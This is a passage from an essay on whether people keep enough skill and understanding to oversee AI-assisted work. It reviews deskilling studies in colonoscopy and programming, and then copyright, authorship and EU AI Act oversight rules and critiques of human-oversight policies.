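Bainbridge argued much the same about plant operators in 1983. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) use the same argument to criticise accounts of meaningful human control for assuming that people can always take over when they need to. They accept that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, but a pilot or a doctor may need the skill before there is time to relearn it. They also concede that the evidence so far is "convergent rather than conclusive".

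Beginners may be affected most. Wu and colleagues point out in their paper on AI and workflows that the tasks best suited to agents are frequent, well defined and easy to check, and that junior staff develop their judgement on these same tasks. An organisation could therefore have good oversight when it introduces an agent and lose it years later without changing any rule, because the new reviewers never did the work their predecessors did.

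People who delegate work to AI may fail to understand a particular piece of work, lose a skill they once had, or never acquire it. An experienced analyst who hasn't read the agent's code doesn't understand this report, but could fix that by spending an afternoon reading the code. A new official who has never worked with pupil records might not see what was wrong with the code even after a week of reading it.

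### Understanding the work at hand

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the program themselves. Afterwards, the students took a surprise test of 12 multiple-choice questions about their own code.

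| What the students had to do | With the agent | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Select the names that appear in their code | 70% | 79% |
| Pick out their own code from two equivalent versions | 59% | 96% |
| Say what a piece of their code was for | 63% | 86% |
| Predict what would happen if the code changed | 74% | 75% |

The students who used the agent hardly recognised their own programs, since guessing would give 50% in the second row. That matters little for control, because people can usually look at the code again. Not knowing what a piece of code is for is more serious. But the two groups were equally good at predicting the effect of a change, which is close to what someone needs to know to intervene. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that the students who used the agent understood how the website behaved but not the code behind it.

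The students then had 20 minutes to extend their programs with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone used the chatbot. Those who had used the agent started with more complete programs, but they did not do significantly better. In a statistical model of the scores, which run from 0 to 1, having used the agent had three effects:

- **Better starting code:** +0.177
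- **Weaker comprehension:** −0.204
- **Everything else:** +0.065

The total is +0.038, which is indistinguishable from zero. Weaker comprehension plausibly explains why the early advantage mostly disappeared, though the model can't prove that it caused the lower scores. The agent also does not appear to have left the students worse off on the later task.

When they used the agent, students who knew little about web development produced programs as accurate as those of students who knew a lot, but understood their programs less well. A manager who sees only the finished programs therefore can't tell who could fix one. The students' ratings of their own understanding tracked their scores, and those who used the agent rated their understanding lower. They liked the agent anyway, and one remarked, "I didn't have to think at all."

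The study covers one small task, and its agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Professional developers may also have ways of understanding code that students lack. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that developers who only partly checked AI-written code tended to lose their understanding of it, but that shared team conventions gave them another way to understand it. If all of a team's programs handle missing records the same way, a developer knows something about a new program before reading it.

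### Losing a skill

The most direct evidence that people lose skills they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas. They looked only at examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

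*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the results for 19 doctors, who averaged 28 years' experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 examinations afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study has serious weaknesses. It compared two periods, so the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and Zhou notes that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which of the later patients were examined without AI. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. However, the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen slightly, which makes the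 fall in overall adenoma detection more convincing. Detection of advanced adenomas and cancers did not fall, although both were rare.

Even if the fall is real, the doctors may not have lost any skill, because three months is a short time to forget something practised for 28 years. They may have become used to the AI pointing things out and looked less carefully on the days without it, which would be closer to automation complacency.

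A later Norwegian trial found no such fall (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
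|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that these doctors did no better or worse afterwards than before. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly at any stage.

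The Norwegian trial is larger than the Polish study and its comparison was planned in advance, so it deserves at least as much weight. But its results don't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). From a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval covers anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. A true loss of two to five percentage points would fit both studies.

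Other researchers are divided too, and there is little evidence so far that relying on AI erodes skills. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills only in the Polish study. Yet in a survey of US health workers cited in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

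### Never acquiring a skill

The evidence is better for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

Programmers who used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who did not, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The AI users were not significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more.

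The averages hide large differences in how people used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
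| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so some may have learned more because they were more curious. Still, the programmers in the last row let the AI write the code, just like those in the first, and did very well on the quiz. This counts against a rule that people must produce the work themselves, and suggests that what they do with what the AI produces may matter more.

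Studies of students also give mixed results. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, describe an experiment where high-school students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did better in mathematics practice but worse in the exam that followed. A version that gave hints but withheld answers prevented this loss. They also cite a meta-analysis of coding studies that found no significant effect of generative AI on learning. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) lists a 2023 trial in which a code generator helped children aged 10 to 17 complete tasks and remember what they had learned, without making them worse at later work by hand.

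People can therefore still learn while using AI assistance. They are least likely to learn when it gives them complete answers and they move on, which is how people normally use an agent at work.

### Which skills judging needs

The second step of the argument, that judging depends on practice, leaves open what people have to practise. Shen and Tamkin consider finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts more important for overseeing AI-written code than writing individual lines. An official who has forgotten the command for merging two lists, for example, can look it up or ask the agent.

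Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions suggests people may not need to be programmers to succeed with a coding agent. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Managers did slightly better than the software group, though perhaps only because they are more likely to tell the agent they are satisfied, which counts as evidence of success.

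Knowing the subject made more difference, especially when something went wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, people rated as experts in the task still reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

These figures can't show which skills people need to detect a silent defect, because a session that ends with one may count as a success. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers knew about every defect, advanced programmers did much better than beginners. The two findings are compatible because people need to know the field in which the error would show, and sometimes that field is programming. A nurse who can't read code might notice that a program calculates an impossible dose, but would probably not notice that it stores passwords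 unprotected.

In the school-meals job, the official needs to understand attendance data but not Python. They need to know that pupils move during the year, so a list from July will leave out those who arrive later. People mostly learn such things by handling records. The accountant in Anthropic's example could tell the agent which rules to enforce, presumably because they had reconciled accounts themselves. A narrower version of the argument therefore holds: people need experience of the work that teaches them what can go wrong, but they can give up the rest.

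Noticing a problem and repairing it are separate skills. If the official suspects that pupils are missing, a colleague can recount them, or the official can spend a day relearning how, but neither will happen if nobody suspects anything. In most office work, people can do without the skill to repair a problem if they can still notice it, though a surgeon in the middle of an operation needs both skills.

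Surgeons have given up some repair skills without the harm they expected. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, better technology had made opening the abdomen unnecessary for many complications. This is a good reason not to preserve every old skill, but someone still had to recognise a complication before the better tools could be used to repair it.

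### Understanding as the aim of mathematics

Some people want to keep understanding for its own sake. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In their view, mathematicians solve problems in order to understand mathematics, so a solution is only a proxy for that understanding.

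This argument is about the purpose of mathematics, and it would hold even if people had perfect control over AI. Suppose a mathematician states a theorem, an AI system proves it in a million lines, and Lean accepts the proof. The mathematician has a good deal of control, having chosen the goal and being able to confirm that the statement is right and decide whether to publish. But if nobody learns why the theorem is true, the medallists would say that the main thing is missing. A student may also understand a published proof completely without having had any control over it.

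The city council values the official's understanding only as a means to a figure it can rely on and someone who can answer for it. It doesn't need the official to enjoy the analysis or remember it a month later, so the medallists' argument gives no reason for the official to do the work by hand. Over the longer term, though, a loss of understanding could also weaken control, because mathematicians who no longer understand new proofs may find it harder to tell whether the next definition means what they intended.

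### Ways to keep skill and understanding

Banning AI for part of the time is hard to enforce. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about a quarter still did.

A gentler approach is to tell people how they have been using AI. Maier and colleagues had 704 people practise fractions with an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Some regularly saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer they reached alone or with general guidance, and 1 point for an answer they had requested.

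The feedback roughly halved the odds that people asked for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and improved results on a later test without AI (odds ratio 1.51). An odds ratio of 1.51 would raise a score of 60% to about 69%. The points had no detectable effect. The experiment was a single short exercise in school arithmetic, so it can't show whether an office worker would still pay attention to such feedback after six months.

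Planted errors can train reviewers as well as test them. Wu and colleagues recommend giving reviewers enough exposure to AI failures to keep their skills current, which becomes harder as agents improve and real failures become rare. A department could give new staff three old reports: one that leaves out pupils, one that counts some twice and one that is correct. This would train them to recognise errors that someone has already thought of, but it would not help them understand a new report they have to sign.

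Rotating tasks, so that everyone does some work without AI, follows Bainbridge's advice for plant operators. It is probably the best remedy for junior staff, who need to do routine work at least for a while. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt this remedy for experienced people. The centres decided by date whether to use AI, so the doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without it, but their detection rate still fell. If the fall is real, occasionally working without AI is not enough. Organisations would also need to measure how well people do without it, as Zhou's hospital does by tracking each doctor's detection rate.

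The remaining option is to work first and then consult the AI. Wu and colleagues advise researchers to do the first coding of survey answers themselves, which would also give junior staff practice in judgement. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who wrote their own code and asked the assistant only conceptual questions learned far more than those who delegated everything, and they took less than three minutes longer on average. Nobody seems to have tested whether this habit preserves skills over years.

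The official can work first without doing the whole job twice. They could draw 50 pupils at random from the programme's September list and follow each one through the records by hand before giving the agent all 2,000. One in ten pupils in the programme left during the year, so the sample would probably include about five leavers, and the chance of it including none is about 0.9 to the power of 50, or half of one per cent. The official would then have to decide how to count leavers before the agent did.

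## What authorship, copyright and oversight rules require people to do

Several kinds of rules say what people must contribute to work done with AI. Copyright law determines who owns the work, authorship policies determine who gets credit for it and who is responsible for its mistakes, and oversight laws require people to watch certain AI systems in use. No rule requires the official to follow 50 pupils through the records before signing the school-meals report. The existing rules could help people keep control or only establish who is to blame when something goes wrong.

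### Copyright and prompts

American copyright law protects a work's expression, such as its particular words or images, but not its ideas, and only if a human created that expression. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with current technology, prompts alone give people too little control to make them authors of the result, because a prompt conveys ideas and the AI system largely determines their expression.

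The Office illustrated this with a long prompt for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The image showed the cat and the pipe, but not the highly detailed wood in the prompt. The system filled in the cat's breed and pose, which the prompt didn't specify, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

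Revising a prompt hundreds of times doesn't make someone the author of the output, according to the Copyright Office. It compares this to rolling dice again, which gives people more results to choose from but no more control over any of them. The Office also rejects "authorship by adoption", the theory that people can become authors of an unplanned result by accepting it as their own. One law professor told the Office that someone who goes to a gallery looking for a picture of an elephant at sunset doesn't become its painter by finding one there.

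Some commenters saw no difference between this and a painter adding paint until the picture looks right. The Office replied that chance does not rule out authorship. Jackson Pollock could not control exactly where his paint landed, but he chose the colours and the number of layers, and placed each addition with his own movements. Other countries apply different standards. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognised a person as the author of an AI-generated image, citing more than 150 prompts and later adjustments.

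In the United States, copyright can cover a person's own work where it remains visible in AI-generated output, their creative changes to that output, and their creative selection and arrangement of the pieces. One artist gave an AI system a drawing of a mask with roses and had it produce a realistic version. The US Copyright Office registered the result, but only for the parts of the original drawing still visible in it.

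### A comic book and a slice of cheese

*Zarya of the Dawn* is a comic book for which Kris Kashtanova wrote the text and generated the pictures with Midjourney, an AI image generator. In February 2023, the US Copyright Office decided that copyright covered the text and the arrangement of text and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. It explained its decision in a letter, which is quoted at length in *Copyright Office*, a blog post on The Volokh Conspiracy. Kashtanova had described using "hundreds or thousands" of prompts, but the Office considered prompts "closer to suggestions than orders". Similarly, a client who asks an artist to draw an old woman in a spaceship is not the author of the drawing, even if the two discuss it at length.

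*A Single Piece of American Cheese* is a single image whose components all came from an AI model. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI company Invoke, selected one of three generated images and then used inpainting, which regenerates one region of a picture and leaves the rest unchanged. He did this more than 35 times in ten minutes, including to add a third eye and the melting cheese. According to Invoke (2025), the company claimed rights in the selection and arrangement of these regions, but not in the regions themselves.

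The Office refused the application in August 2024 but accepted it in January 2025, after Invoke sent more evidence, including a time-lapse video. *Cheese and AI* (Patry Copyright Blog, 2025) points out that the changes to the image were slight, and that proof that a person had made creative choices persuaded the Office. Invoke was open about wanting to find the minimum the Office would accept.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (2025) supports the registration but calls the distinction between prompting and inpainting false, because people also use prompts to inpaint. They do, but inpainting lets them control where a change goes and what stays the same. It is more like letting an agent do one step at a time, as many of the experienced developers did, than like asking for a whole new picture.

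### Thaler and Allen

Two lawsuits have tested the requirement for a human author. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture he described as "Created autonomously by machine" and listed his AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2025. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal. The appeals court's decision therefore stands, but because Thaler had claimed no human contribution, the case doesn't settle how much human contribution is enough.

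Allen v. Perlmutter comes closer to that question. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, and it won an award at the Colorado State Fair. According to McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, the Copyright Office refused to register the work three times in 2022 and 2023, and Allen then sued. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) noted that the case was still pending in late May 2026.

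Allen had also altered the picture with editing software. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says he could probably have registered these changes if he had disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. He refused because he wanted to register the whole work. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether his prompts make him the author of what Midjourney produced. The Office says it has registered thousands of works made with AI, so using AI does not by itself prevent registration.

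### Owning work that nobody has checked

The Copyright Office's reasoning partly resembles the argument that people must keep more than the goal or final approval. In both, someone who describes or accepts a result may have decided very little about it. But copyright concerns control over expression, which a person can have without knowing whether the content is correct.

Suppose the school-meals agent returns twenty short passages and ten charts. The official selects the best ones and arranges them into an original report, but never counts the pupils. Copyright could well protect that arrangement, even though the report's main figure is wrong. Suppose instead that the official tells the agent to count every pupil on the September list, notices that 120 are missing and has the agent correct the table, but leaves the wording and layout to the agent. The official has controlled the most important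 decision in the report but probably has no copyright in it, because copyright does not cover methods or facts.

This makes a copyright registration poor evidence of meaningful human control. That isn't a defect in copyright law, which exists to encourage people to create things, not to make reports accurate. Copyright ownership also doesn't reliably show who is to blame, since someone who publishes a false accusation can be liable for it whoever owns the words. Even the legal author may not be the person who made the choices. American law treats an employer as the author of work its employees make as part of their job, so Invoke is the legal author of the cheese picture.

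### Authorship in journals and at conferences

Scientific authorship is more closely tied to responsibility. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires authors to meet all four of its authorship criteria. The official's part in the school-meals report shows how much these criteria require, although the report is not a medical paper.

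| An author must | The official in the school-meals job |
|---|---|
| Contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data | Arguably met: the official chose the question |
| Draft the work or critically review its important intellectual content | Doubtful: the official read the text, but did not examine how the agent counted pupils |
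| Approve the final version | Met |
| Agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work and to see that questions about its accuracy are resolved | Met, if the official agrees |

The ICMJE does not allow AI systems to be authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy and integrity. Human authors have to disclose how they used AI and carefully review the output, which can sound authoritative and still be wrong. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, adopted similar rules for its 2026 meeting. Authors had to disclose their use of language models and remained responsible for everything in the paper, including any falsehoods a model introduced. Breaking the rules could lead to rejection without review.

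The ICMJE's criteria are better than a signature alone because they require the person who accepts responsibility to have contributed to the work and reviewed it critically. But an editor can rarely observe whether an author did the review and mostly has to take the author's word for it. Holding people responsible may make them more careful, which helps if they would otherwise not bother to check, but it doesn't show them where to look. The official already wanted a correct report but had no sign that pupils were missing.

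### Credit for AI-written mathematics

In mathematics, people disagree about whether to name a human author. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

Anthropic's practice may well be the most accurate way to describe where a proof came from. If Claude found the argument and wrote it down, naming a mathematician who did neither would be misleading. But naming Claude does not identify anyone who can answer for an error. A company can answer for one, at least by correcting or withdrawing the paper, but its name does not show whether any person there understood the theorem. The tracing condition requires at least one person who did, so the company's name is not enough to meet it.

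Under the Leiden Declaration's position that only people can receive credit, a mathematician who contributed little may end up as the author of a proof found by an AI system, and readers may assume that the mathematician understands it. Papers could avoid this by stating which system produced the proof and separately naming a person who confirmed that the formal statement means what the paper claims.

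### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Oversight laws come closer to requiring control, because they regulate what happens while a system is in use. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams, so that people can oversee them effectively. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of Article 14 as reducing the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate.

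As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system and the arrangements around it must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

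A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must, in most cases, separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

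Article 14 requires overseers to have both the power to intervene and the knowledge to do so, two of the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. A signature alone is far from enough. The article also places the main duties on companies and other organisations, so an employer cannot comply just by telling an employee to be careful. An overseer who has no time or training has grounds to say the employer has failed.

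The requirement about automation bias is weaker. Being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, and the programmers who overlooked silent defects had been warned that the supplied checks were incomplete. A provider might try to comply with an on-screen notice, which people would soon stop reading. Showing the official how many pupils are behind each average would help more than a reminder not to trust the agent too much. In any case, the school-meals report would probably fall outside Article 14, since it evaluates a programme and isn't used to decide which pupils get meals.

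### The moral crumple zone

A poorly designed oversight role can be worse for the person who holds it than having no role at all. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people with limited control over an automated system can end up with most of the blame when it fails. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the blame they take protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

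One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the early blame went to the operators, who had misunderstood what was happening. The backup monitors on the healthcare platform had the same fault as the light.

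In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. The driver could have braked and was at fault for not watching the road, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had created a role that people tend to perform badly, because complacency is predictable when the job is to watch a car drive itself.

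The official could end up in the same position. If a journalist discovered the missing pupils, the city could truthfully say that a human had approved the report. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. Elish's argument still leaves room to blame overseers. An official who had seen a count of 1,880 and ignored it would deserve much of the criticism. Blame should depend on whether the person had a fair chance to notice the problem and do something about it.

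### Green's critique of oversight policies

Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies on government algorithms, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Some of the policies restricted fully automated decisions, some emphasised that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green found two flaws in this approach:

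1. The evidence suggests that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong.
2. The policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because the promise of a human check makes the algorithms seem safe.

The second flaw means that a human check can do harm even if it catches some errors. Suppose a reviewer catches four in ten of a system's errors. If the system makes ten errors in every 1,000 decisions, six get through. But if having a reviewer makes an agency feel safe accepting a cheaper system that makes 20 errors, twelve get through, which is more than the ten the better system would have made without a reviewer.

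Green would put the burden of proof on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One reply is that Green's first point depends on the task. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend is extremely difficult, and it may take years to learn the right answer. Counting the rows in a table or checking a formal proof is much easier. People can oversee AI effectively where a good check exists, as with the school-meals figures, but this reply doesn't apply to work such as summarising police interviews.

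Another reply is to divide oversight among several people. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report on one patient, a developer might check whether the system's accuracy is declining across many patients, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain the system. The developer can notice patterns that don't show up in any single report. Johann Laux, a co-author of the paper, had earlier proposed designing oversight around distrust of the overseers, with collective decisions, limited terms and a duty to give reasons.

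Layered oversight is a sensible answer to the limits of individual attention, but it needs testing too, because people in each layer may assume that someone in another has done the checking. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework but no evidence that layered oversight catches more errors. They accept that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible, but do not say what should happen then. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is close to what Green wants agencies to demonstrate.

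Green's proposal also relies on human judgement, and officials can approve a bad system as readily as a bad report. But they approve a system once, with time to gather evidence, while a reviewer has to be alert every day. For the school-meals job, the education department could test several officials on old reports, some with pupils missing, before it relied on anyone's signature. If most of them signed the faulty reports, the department would have to change the check or stop delegating the analysis.
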